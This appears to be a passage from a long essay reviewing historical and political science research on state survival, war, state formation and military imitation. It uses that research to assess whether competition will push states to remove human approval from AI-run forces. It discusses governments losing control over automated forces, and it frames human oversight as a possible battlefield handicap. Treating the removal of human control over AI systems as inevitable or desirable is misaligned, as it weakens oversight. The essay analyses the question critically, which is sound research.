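States rarely die, which supports an objection Wendt took from McKeown's *The limitations of "structural" theories of commercial policy* (1986), that states survive too easily for selection to change them much. Firms die far more often. About 8% of American firms close in a typical year, so bankruptcy could weed out the weaker shoe stores in Waltz's example within a couple of generations.

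Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko shows how badly run a state could be and still survive. Fazal describes how Mobutu could concentrate on taking the country's wealth for himself, partly because he did not need a strong army to defend its borders. Under the pressure Waltz described, a neighbour should have punished such a government long before it lasted three decades. Rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda did overthrow Mobutu in 1997, but the state survived under a new name.

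One reply to this objection comes from the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who estimated that about 600,000 independent political units existed in 1000 BC, most of them villages or small groups of villages. Today there are about 200 states. This decline of more than 99.9% suggests that political survival has not always been easy, and large territorial states may dominate today partly because other units were eliminated.

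But a decline from 600,000 units to about 200 over three thousand years is a net loss of only about 0.26% a year, roughly half the rate at which states died in Fazal's period. A low rate can have a large effect if it continues for long enough. Carneiro's estimate is also very rough, and some of the lost units must have joined larger ones willingly. The estimate supports Dafoe's view that competition shapes societies over centuries and continents, but it doesn't support a prediction about the next few decades.

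The table compares the rates. Each row assumes that only laggards die, so its time is close to the shortest possible at that rate.

| Population | Yearly death rate | Years for adopters to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| American firms | 8% | 50 |
| New Guinea clans, highest rate | 1.5% | 290 |
| States, 1816–2016, Butcher and Griffiths (rough) | 0.9% | 470 |
| New Guinea clans, median rate | 0.7% | 600 |
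| States, 1816–1945, Fazal | 0.5% | 860 |
| Political units since 1000 BC, Carneiro (net loss) | 0.26% | 1,700 |
| States since 1945, assuming ten violent deaths | 0.08% | 5,300 |

The last row assumes an average of 150 states since 1945. At the rate in that row, the change would take about as long as states have existed.

### Whether conquest is returning

The rate of state deaths could rise again. Fazal attributes much of the decline in violent state deaths after 1945 to a norm against taking other states' territory by force. The United States helped write this norm into the United Nations Charter and had the power to enforce it, as it did in 1991 when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

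Fazal's *Conquests Are Back* (2025) argues that the norm against conquest is now crumbling. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an attempt to take an entire country, and international outrage has faded since. She thinks small seizures, such as Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, may harm the norm more than attempts to conquer whole states, because they provoke a weaker response. If the norm fails, she expects buffer states such as Mongolia, Nepal and Bhutan to be especially vulnerable.

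The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, have similar fears. In *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (2025), they observe that no UN member has ever disappeared as a result of conquest. But they think three of the five permanent members of the Security Council now seem willing to abandon the prohibition. Russia has invaded Ukraine, China has built bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and President Trump has refused to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force.

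Other researchers doubt that the norm had so much effect. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take whole states had become rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. States now tend to seize a small area, often one with few people and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it. Altman concludes that states are avoiding war rather than respecting borders. On this evidence, a state that falls behind today is more likely to lose a small area of territory than its independence.

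Restraint in conquest also predates the UN. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, shows that European powers took no formally established colonies from one another between 1815 and 1914, even as they conquered peoples in Africa and Asia whose sovereignty they did not recognise. This fits Fazal's evidence about embassies. A state's survival depended partly on whether the strongest states counted it as one of their own kind, and a better army could not easily change that.

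The chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether state death declined after 1945 in the developing world alone. It finds a decline among "territorial contenders", groups that govern territory without recognition as sovereign states, but not among sovereign states. This fits poorly with a norm against conquest, which is supposed to protect sovereign states above all. The result suggests that the decline in worldwide data depends heavily on rich countries, many of them in Europe. Developing countries are not necessarily dying at a high rate now, since there would also be no decline if few of them had died before 1945.

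Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, estimates that about 80% of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Another 24 pairs, about 7%, have an active dispute that has involved military force in the past two decades. New disputes are very rare once a border has gone twenty years without one. Schultz therefore regards the reopening of settled borders around the world as the least likely possibility, though also the most destabilising.

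Ukraine remains the most important test of the norm. *The Price of Peace in Ukraine*, written four years after the invasion, argues that accepting a new border could end the war and that the goal of recovering all of Ukraine's territory is implausible. International recognition of such a border would seriously breach the norm, and Fazal warns that it could tempt other states to try the same. Ukraine would still survive as a state.

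Even if states died at the pre-1945 rate of 0.5% a year, only about one of today's 195 states would die each year, so elimination would still take centuries. A revival of conquest could affect the surviving states much sooner. Hathaway and Patrick expect that states that stop trusting international law to protect them will build up their own forces, and some may seek nuclear weapons.

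## What war between states has favoured

Elimination usually takes centuries, but human societies have competed for thousands of years, and some practices have spread almost everywhere. The oldest large example is farming, which Assadi uses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to argue that competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

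However, competition did not determine how farmers governed themselves. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues found that states larger than 100,000 square kilometres most often appeared about two thousand years after farming. In 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BC, no such state had formed by AD 1500. People there farmed for two thousand years or more in villages, chiefdoms and small kingdoms.

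### From war to taxes to administrators

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war shaped government, which he summed up as "war made the state, and the state made war". In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he compared European rulers to racketeers who charge for protection against dangers they partly create.

Tilly's account starts with a lord who fights his neighbours and takes the men, food and weapons he needs from the people in his territory. To do this every year, he needs tax collectors, accountants and courts. He also has to disarm or buy off local nobles, who might otherwise keep the taxes or join his enemies. When taxes come in too slowly he borrows, which gives him a reason to protect the merchants and bankers who lend to him. All this makes it easier to pay for the next war, which is usually more expensive. A lord who puts little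 effort into war is likely to lose his land to one who puts in more. Tilly stressed that these rulers did not set out to build modern states and usually did not foresee them.

French royal debt shows how quickly the costs of war grew. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% interest to continue his war against Charles V. The debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, or eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes that rose during a war seldom fell back to their old level. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level.

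This link between armies and bureaucracies matters to the argument about AI because it suggests how a change in fighting could force a change in civil administration. But Tilly did not think it forced the same change everywhere. Brandenburg-Prussia had a small population and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours, so it built an immense bureaucracy. Holland collected high taxes with a small staff because its economy was rich and commercial. *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's later work, describes two basic paths, one relying on coercion and usually taken by princes, the other relying on capital and usually taken by city-states. States that combined the two eventually prevailed.

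Tilly's history also includes a case in which military competition favoured rulers who took back control of forces they had left to others. Medieval kings could not fight a war without lords who brought their own armies and might change sides. In the 1620s Louis XIII, advised by Cardinal Richelieu, began destroying the castles of rebel lords, and within about half a century the French crown had a real monopoly on armed force. By the later eighteenth century most European monarchs commanded permanent professional armies. Like the medieval kings, a government that considers handing its forces to AI has reason to ask whom those forces will obey in a crisis.

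Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", only illustrations. He was wary of explanations that start from a single weapon. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that better cannon made large states necessary in the fifteenth century, because small castles could no longer resist. Tilly answered that effective siege artillery came too late to explain the change, and that engineers soon designed fortresses that could withstand it. But those fortresses were expensive, which gave an advantage to states with more taxpayers.

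### Leagues that could not make promises

In 1300 it was not obvious that territorial kingdoms would prevail in Europe over the rivals Spruyt studied. City-states, mostly in Italy, and leagues of towns, such as the Hansa in northern Europe, were also profiting from growing trade. Both had declined markedly by the mid-seventeenth century.

Spruyt attributes the success of territorial states partly to their ability to make believable promises. A king could sign a treaty and make his subjects keep it. The Hansa had no borders and little power over its towns, so a foreign government could not be sure who would honour an agreement. English kings asked for a list of member towns so that they would know whom to hold responsible, but the league avoided giving them a definitive one. Kings preferred to deal with governments organised like their own, so a town that wanted to trade with them had a reason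 to rely less on the league. City-states had borders and governments that could sign treaties, and other states continued to deal with them, so exclusion explains their decline less well than the Hansa's.

A defender of Tilly can reply that the same weakness lost battles. The political scientist Scott Abramson gives two examples in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016). When the Hansa fought the Danish crown in 1360, it could not make all its towns take part. The Swabian League, in southern Germany, raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385, as many as any major power could field. But its army needed the consent of some forty commissioners, one for each city, to carry out a manoeuvre. Partly for this reason, a smaller force of allied lords defeated it at Döffingen in 1388. The need for the commissioners' consent is a close parallel to requiring human approval for every shot,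 and it supports the third premise of the argument about AI, that such a requirement can put an army at a disadvantage in battle.

The leagues' loose organisation hurt them in both war and diplomacy, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to their decline. Abramson regards leagues as alliances between small states, and many member towns outlived them. Lübeck, the leading city of the Hansa, remained independent until the 1860s, apart from a few years under Napoleon.

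### Whether large states won in Europe

If war favoured states with large armies and tax revenues, small states should have died out as war became more expensive. Abramson tested this by mapping every European state from 1100 to 1790, including hundreds of tiny principalities and free cities that earlier studies had left out. He counted a territory as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation.

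The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states such as Russia account for that rise. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Among states that had already lasted a century, a large state (at the 75th percentile of size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a small one (at the 25th). This relationship did not change when firearms, artillery and standing armies spread.

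Abramson argues that before the French Revolution a rich city could hire the soldiers it lacked. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France. He also argues that small states formed where towns grew and large ones where they did not. Towns might also have grown because small states governed them well, so he looked at random changes in climate that made some places better for growing wheat. Those places gained more towns, and their political authority became more fragmented.

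The most direct reply uses the same map. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, combined Abramson's borders with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They argue that counting states gives too much weight to tiny ones, and they measure territorial concentration instead. They square each state's share of Europe's territory and add up the results:

concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

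Concentration is the sum of the squares of each state's share of the land, which equals the probability that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. Ten equal states give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one state then grows to cover half the continent while the other half splits into fifty equal pieces, the typical state shrinks from 10% of the land to 1%, but concentration rises to about 0.26. Something similar happened in Europe between 1490 and 1790, when the number of states fell only from 263 to 215 while concentration rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

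Cederman and colleagues then distinguished between land that states took from wartime opponents and land they gained in other ways. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war. The Habsburgs first grew by marriage and later by conquest from the Ottomans, and France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war. When two states fought, the larger usually gained, and states that had already won land in war tended to win more. The researchers also found that large states had seemed more likely to die because they died more often than small ones in peacetime, when dynasties merged their lands. In wartime, small states died far more often than large ones.

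This is good evidence that war enlarged the great powers. It fits unequal growth among states better than their elimination, since the number of states fell by a fifth, and Cederman and colleagues find little support for a process driven only by conquest and absorption. Because they measure land, not institutions, the data cannot show that the winners won because of their tax administration. Sweden took so much from conquered parts of Germany during the Thirty Years' War that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

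The trend also reversed. Concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century but fell to 0.17, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and norms against conquest explain the fall. War may also have less effect on how governments develop when the losing states survive. Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back In*, argues that recent wars have had contradictory effects on state building for this reason.

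### European conquests overseas

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), which covers roughly 1500 to 1750, J. C. Sharman disputes the view, held by many historians, that Europe's overseas empires prove its armies and states were the best. In these historians' account, constant war at home taught Europeans to drill infantry, build artillery and pay for both, and they then used these advantages against everyone else.

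Sharman points out that Europeans seldom used their new kind of army overseas. Small bands of adventurers conquered much of the Americas with the help of many thousands of local allies and diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. In Asia, chartered companies held ports and sea routes, and mostly deferred to the land empires. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb in the 1680s, it lost, apologised and paid a fine. A Chinese force expelled the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. Nearer Europe, a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese one in 1578, and the Portuguese king died in the battle. Sharman also doubts that rulers could reliably learn from war which practices worked, because wars were infrequent and each outcome had many causes.

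One reply is that European warfare also produced fortresses and armed ships, which let a few hundred men hold a port against a much larger force. Another is that Sharman's period ends just before the largest conquests in India. In 1765 the East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It spent much of the money on Indian soldiers, and by the 1850s it controlled most of the subcontinent. That sequence of taxes, soldiers and territory is close to Tilly's, but a trading company with shareholders carried it out, so even here success in war did not require one particular kind of organisation.

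### Why China became one state and Europe did not

Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares two periods of intense competition between states in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). Rival kingdoms in China fought from 656 BC until 221 BC, when Qin conquered the last of them, but no state conquered all its rivals in Europe between 1495 and 1815, the years she covers. If competition led to only one result, she reasons, both periods should have ended the same way.

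Hui's explanation is based on the choices rulers made. In the fourth century BC, Qin registered its households, taxed them directly, conscripted their men and appointed officials to govern them. It also bribed ministers in rival kingdoms and broke up alliances against it. European kings of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries hired mercenaries, sold government offices and let private contractors collect taxes. Hui calls these methods self-weakening because they brought in money quickly but left kings with less control and larger debts. Revolutionary France adopted conscription and direct administration, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. By then, however, his opponents could copy some of his methods.

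A critic could reply that Europe's mountains and seas made it harder to conquer, and that two cases are too few to separate the effects of geography from those of strategy. Institutions also spread by means other than war. Huang and Kang, cited by Cederman and colleagues, found that imitation and learning did more than war to create the states of East Asia in the first millennium AD.

Hui's comparison partly supports the argument about AI, because Qin's reforms helped one state eliminate its rivals. But Qin won with more direct control over its soldiers and taxes than European kings had. Hui also argues that Chinese rulers made concessions to peasants, such as land and access to justice, while they needed peasants to fight rival kingdoms, and that these concessions weakened once no rivals remained. If she is right, competition sometimes protects ordinary people's influence over government,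 and a final victory can remove it. Qin itself collapsed within fifteen years of unifying China, though later dynasties kept much of its administration.

### Horses, iron and the growth of empires

An author who argues from individual cases can pick the ones that fit. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) instead simulated three thousand years of war across Africa, Europe and Asia. They divided the map into 100-kilometre squares and began with an independent community in every farming square. Each community could have "ultrasocial traits", which stand for institutions that help very large groups cooperate, such as professional bureaucracies and education systems. These traits took resources to maintain, so communities lost them more easily than they gained them.

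Communities in the simulation attacked their neighbours, and larger ones with more of these traits usually won. A defeated community might then take on the winner's traits. This became more likely as military technology spread outwards from the Eurasian grasslands, where nomads had fought on horseback. Mountains helped the defenders.

The researchers compared the results with historical maps of every state larger than 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Their model explained 65% of the variation in how often each square had belonged to such a state, but only 16% without the spread of military technology. The first large states in the simulation appeared in Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China, as they did in history, although those places had no built-in advantage except their location.

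Russell Thomas, a computational social scientist, criticised the model in a letter to the journal that had published it (Thomas 2013). He wanted it compared with a simpler model in which complex societies spread from the early river valleys along trade routes, without war. Turchin replied in *How Do You Eat an Elephant?* that the paper had tested three alternatives, and that Thomas's model would assume the early centres that Turchin's had produced. He invited Thomas to build it anyway. Until someone builds that model, the 65% shows that war can explain the pattern, but not that war explains it better than trade does.

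Thomas also complained that the traits could stand for any resource that makes a region powerful. Turchin answered that they represent something more specific, because they benefit a whole society while burdening the groups within it. This is a reasonable defence, and the simulation can show that war favoured this kind of cooperation. But the model records each trait only as present or absent, so it cannot establish whether bureaucracy worked better than a shared religion.

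In the 2022 analysis, Turchin and colleagues used historical records instead of simulated states. The records came from Seshat, a databank that covers 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BC to AD 1900. They measured a society's complexity by its size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They then tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 factors to see which factors in one century predicted complexity in the next. The factors included irrigation, trade, social class, religion and the intensity of war, which they judged by the variety of weapons and armour.

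Iron and cavalry had by far the strongest effect on all three measures. The variety of weapons and the productivity and age of farming also helped. Factors such as trade, irrigation and public works added little once the model included war and farming. In the model's equation for size, one point means ten times larger, and the joint arrival of iron and cavalry adds 0.32 points over the next century. Since 10^0.32 is about 2.1, a society that gained both could expect to be roughly twice as large after a century as it would otherwise have been. Growth then continued for several centuries before levelling off.

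The study gives typical delays between a new practice and the larger states that followed. In Hawaii, which it discusses separately, the delay was much shorter. Kamehameha, the ruler of one chiefdom, obtained European guns soon after James Cook's visit in 1778 and controlled every island by 1810.

| New practice | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | States larger than 100,000 km² | About 2,000 years |
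| Cavalry in Eurasia | Empires larger than 3 million km² | 300–400 years |
| Gunpowder weapons | European colonial empires | 300–400 years |
| European guns in Hawaii | One kingdom across the islands | About 30 years |

Hawaii shows that a military advantage can be decisive within a generation, at least among a few small rivals with nobody to protect them. Over larger areas this took centuries, and modern technology changes much faster than that. Assadi argues that when technology changes rapidly, the next level arrives before competition can settle on the institutions best suited to the current one. He expects selection to become stronger again if technological progress slows.

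The 2022 study is stronger evidence than the simulation because it tested rival explanations against each other. But other research on the question is less independent than the number of publications suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of mathematical approaches to history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which used Seshat. The 2022 study's measure of government combines eleven features into one score. Two societies with equal scores could have quite different institutions, so a link between war and a higher score doesn't show which particular features, if any, war favoured.

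How societies were governed had little effect on the spread of weapons. *Rise of the war machines*, which traces military technology over almost ten thousand years, found that world population, connections between regions, and advances such as ironworking and riding predicted its development, while the size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no major difference. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, and Turchin and colleagues point out that the Comanches, who had no central government, used horses to dominate the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century.

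War did not reliably produce the institutions a society needed. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many societies shrank because they failed to develop new ways of governing a larger area or coping with changed conditions.

### Simulated state systems

Political scientists have also simulated rivalry among states, so they can run the same scenario many times. In *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll gave states on an artificial map different rules for when to fight and whom to support. Many runs ended with one state ruling the map. How long several states coexisted depended on the rules they followed and on how much they lost or gained by fighting.

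In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Lars-Erik Cederman, who later led the study of European borders, simulated small states on a grid. Some were "predators" that attacked when they had a large enough advantage, and the others fought only in defence. Conquered states became provinces and paid taxes to their conqueror. Some runs ended with several great powers and others with a single empire. Defensive alliances and technology that favoured the defender could make a single empire more likely, probably because they kept most predators small, so a predator that did grow large had no rival of its own size.

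The states in these models are far simpler than real ones and can use only strategies chosen in advance. Models of this kind cannot predict how AI will affect the survival of states. But both models undermine the assumption that a strategy is strong or weak in itself. An aggressive state may prosper among weak neighbours and be destroyed among other aggressors, so the practice that competition favours can change as the surviving states change.

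### Particular institutions or general capacity

Britain and Poland show how much the form of a restriction on government can matter. In the eighteenth century both had parliaments that limited the king's power. British governments needed Parliament's consent to tax, yet they raised more money than their rivals, partly because lenders trusted a debt that Parliament had guaranteed. In Poland a single deputy could block any law, including one to pay for a larger army, and the country could not defend itself when its neighbours began to divide it in 1772.

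The two parliaments intervened at different points. Parliament in London decided how much to spend and could bring down ministers who lost a war, but it let admirals decide how to fight. A Polish deputy could stop the state from preparing for war, and the Swabian commissioners had to agree on troop movements while facing the enemy. Poland and Swabia suffered in war for their arrangements and Britain did not, although all three gave people other than the commander some control. Prussia, meanwhile, became a great power without an elected parliament. States therefore needed money and soldiers to compete, but governments that answered to very different people could raise them.

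In the nearest AI equivalent of the British arrangement, officials would set limits on targets and areas beforehand and keep the power to stop the system, but would not approve each shot. Past military competition gives no general reason to think that an army run this way would lose to one without such limits.

Some practices became almost unavoidable. Because nothing else could replace cavalry, empires bordering the steppe needed it whatever their form of government, and China went to great lengths to obtain horses. Removing human control could become necessary in the same way if it gave states an advantage they could not get otherwise. If faster checks, limits set in advance or better defences gave most of the same advantage, states with quite different degrees of human control could remain rivals for a long time, as Britain and Prussia did with different constitutions.

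## How fast and how closely states copy one another

The looser form of the fourth premise doesn't require any state to be destroyed, because governments copy a rival that is pulling ahead before anyone conquers them. The argument then depends on how quickly threatened states copy their rivals, and on whether that copying includes removing people from decisions.

### Twenty technologies over two centuries

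The broadest data on the speed of copying come from Milner and Solstad, who followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They calculated the annual growth in the amount of each technology per person in each country, producing more than 90,000 growth rates. Most of this growth was copying in a broad sense, because most countries take their technology from abroad.

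Milner and Solstad wanted to explain why technology adoption speeds up and slows down worldwide. New technology usually hurts somebody at home, such as an established industry, and the losers press the government to block it. A government that fears foreign pressure has more reason to refuse them. In Milner and Solstad's model, a much weaker state backs down in a dispute, so a little more technology would not help it. Two states of similar strength may both refuse to back down, and then a small improvement can decide the result. Milner and Solstad therefore expected faster adoption when power was spread more evenly among states.

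They measured how unevenly power was spread with a standard index:

concentration = √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ² − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of states and each *s* is one state's share of world power, averaged over six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has all the power. If ten of 100 states split all the power equally, the index would be 0.30. The actual index has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

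When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, average adoption rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the higher rate, the amount of a technology in use doubles in about 12.5 years instead of 16.5. The effect was larger than those Milner and Solstad found for civil war, war between states or a change in how democratic a country was.

### Whether competition caused the faster adoption

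Milner and Solstad offer several kinds of evidence that competition was the cause. To examine timing, they used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help predict another once the second series' own past is taken into account. Changes in concentration helped predict later adoption, but adoption did not help predict later concentration. The relationship became about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. It also held when they controlled for adoption in nearby countries and for the pace of invention.

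One example is Sweden, whose parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. The military value of railways was already well known, so fear of war seems to have changed Swedish minds. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

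A sceptic could object that concentration has the same value for every country in a given year, so the 90,000 growth rates are matched to only 188 yearly values of concentration. Milner and Solstad's margins of error allow for links between different years of one technology in one country, but not for a boom that lifts every country at once. When they repeated the analysis with one observation per year, concentration alone still accounted for about 40% of the variation in worldwide adoption. But concentration changes slowly, and many other things also changed slowly over the same two centuries, so the correlation could reflect those other changes instead.

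The index also includes steel and energy, which depend on technology. When Milner and Solstad recalculated the index without them, the effect became slightly larger. The Swedish case is weaker support than it looks. Concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate should add less than half a percentage point to yearly adoption. The fighting was more than a thousand miles away, but it involved Sweden's neighbour Russia, which explains the decision better than a small change in the worldwide index does.

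The study's main limitation for the argument about AI is that it counts physical things. Milner and Solstad say they did not look at management practices, and the number of telephones in a country does not show who makes its decisions. In Sweden, the government gave a naval engineer wide powers to plan the main railway lines, so adopting railways gave officials more to decide. The study supports the claim that rivalry makes states acquire AI sooner, but it has no bearing on whether they will then stop requiring an officer's approval.

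### Prussian armies in South America

Armies copy forms of organisation as well as machines. *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (Resende-Santos, 2007) describes how Chile imported the Prussian army almost whole, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff. The chapter comes from a book that extends Waltz's theory to explain why Chile, Argentina and Brazil copied European armies. Argentina followed about ten years after Chile. *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, also by Resende-Santos, quotes Argentina's war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warning in 1896 that armies could no longer be improvised.

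Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) reprints part of the historian Andrew Kirkendall's review of the book. Kirkendall thinks Resende-Santos's main achievement is to show how much the three countries feared each other. Chile began its reforms before it had finished fighting Peru and Bolivia, because it expected a war with Argentina next. Argentina could afford to follow once its economy boomed. Brazil was the slowest, although the first two presidents of its republic were soldiers who knew how poor the army was. Its national government was weak, many civilians distrusted the army, and the state governments prevented compulsory military service.

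This is some of the best evidence for imitation under threat, because the reforms followed a visible victory and began among states that feared their neighbours. But all three countries reformed at very different speeds, even though they were rivals. Madrid and Schenoni (2024), in *Reining in Rebellion*, attribute the growth of professional armies in South America to an export boom as well as to the threat of war. They also find that these armies largely ended the continent's revolts, so governments had a reason to want them even without a foreign enemy.

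Kirkendall mentions that civilian governments introduced the reforms, which in the long term weakened civilian authority over the military. Nobody had copied Prussia in order to give generals more political power. A government that adopts AI to defend itself could likewise lose control as a side effect, even if its rival had never given up control.

### What a state needs in order to copy

Brazil's experience fits the argument that *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) makes about six great powers over three hundred years. Threats give a state a reason to copy the leading states, but it can do so only if it can raise enough money and people from its own society. A state that cannot may carry on as before, even if its position is dangerous.

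Even a state with enough money may delay military reform. Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025), in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*, note that Russia's tax revenue rose from 9.2% of its economy in 1998 to 24.5% in 2006, yet Russia began its main military reforms only after its 2008 war with Georgia. They argue that leaders usually need such a shock before they turn revenue into a better army. Their evidence is a single case, which they present as an illustration.

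Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. It spreads slowly if it is expensive, or if it threatens what a military regards as its main task or the standing of its senior officers. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

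Horowitz applied this to AI. Software that searches drone video for objects was easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's career, but software that helps to run a battle is harder to adopt because it changes which skills earn promotion. If he is right, some armies will keep people in charge for reasons unrelated to how well the army fights. Waltz's theory predicts that such armies will eventually suffer for it, but the British navy kept preferring battleships for about two decades before the Second World War exposed the mistake.

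### Weapons too complex to copy

Some states try hard to copy and still fail. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. They compare Germany, which built a battleship to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which had struggled to match American stealth fighters.

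*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), an interview, explains why stolen blueprints are not enough to copy a modern fighter. The aircraft has hundreds of thousands of parts, and an impurity in a turbine blade or a slight error in a cooling hole can destroy it. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes exists only in the experience of large teams. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

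Others see copying as more effective. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), most of China's current military capability comes from absorbing foreign technology, though advanced systems remain difficult to copy. Both claims can be true if copying works but takes decades. The Gillis' 2019 forecast about drones turned out badly. They said the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded, and that most countries lacked the communications needed to use drones in war.

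Simple weapons spread quickly, and stronger states sometimes copy weaker ones. Russia began firing Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2022. In July 2025 the United States presented LUCAS, an attack drone that the encyclopedia article *Drone warfare* describes as reverse engineered from the Shahed and priced at $35,000. Shephard Media's *First confirmed US one‑way drone strike on Iran sharpens Pentagon UAV expansion* reports that the US military has since used low-cost attack drones of this kind against Iran.

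AI has features of both the jet engine and the cheap drone. Training a leading model takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, but a finished model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Connecting it reliably to an army's sensors, radios and weapons is more like building a fighter. But once that work is done, removing human approval might only mean changing a setting. The Gillis' argument therefore applies to building an automated force good enough to trust, but it gives little reason to expect that a state with such a force would find it difficult to remove human approval.

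### Whether AI will spread like electricity

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, and doubt that it should be compared to a single weapon. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in many other things before its benefits appear. Ding and Dafoe studied how armed forces adopted electricity between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War.

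Armed forces took decades to bring radio and centrally controlled gunfire into full use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and British warships carried radio by 1900, but the Royal Navy's global radio network was still patchy in 1914. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, yet by 1914 only half its battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from a central position. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their own ships. The dispute was also about who would make decisions at sea, and the officers delayed radio but did not stop it.

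Ding and Dafoe argue that civilian industry determined which armed forces gained most from electrification. Around 1910 an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned $100. Russia subsidised electrical firms and trained its own specialists, but it had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian orders and captured about 100,000 men. Yet Russia's submarines were not far behind Britain's, because a navy could build good submarines with a small group of specialists. This makes it less likely that Russia failed at electrification simply because it was poor or conservative.

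Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable, starting from the advances of the early 2010s, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They base this on one historical case, and they acknowledge that the delay before a new general-purpose technology raises productivity seems to have shortened over time.

AI resembles electricity in its range of uses and its dependence on civilian firms. But electricity needed generators, cables and new factories, while AI runs largely on computers and networks that armed forces already have. AI can also write some of the software that connects it to other systems, so the 2050s seem too late an estimate. A more lasting point in the paper is that a military with one dynamo had not yet electrified. Similarly, a headquarters where every officer has a chatbot may still plan and fight as it did before.

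### The delay in years

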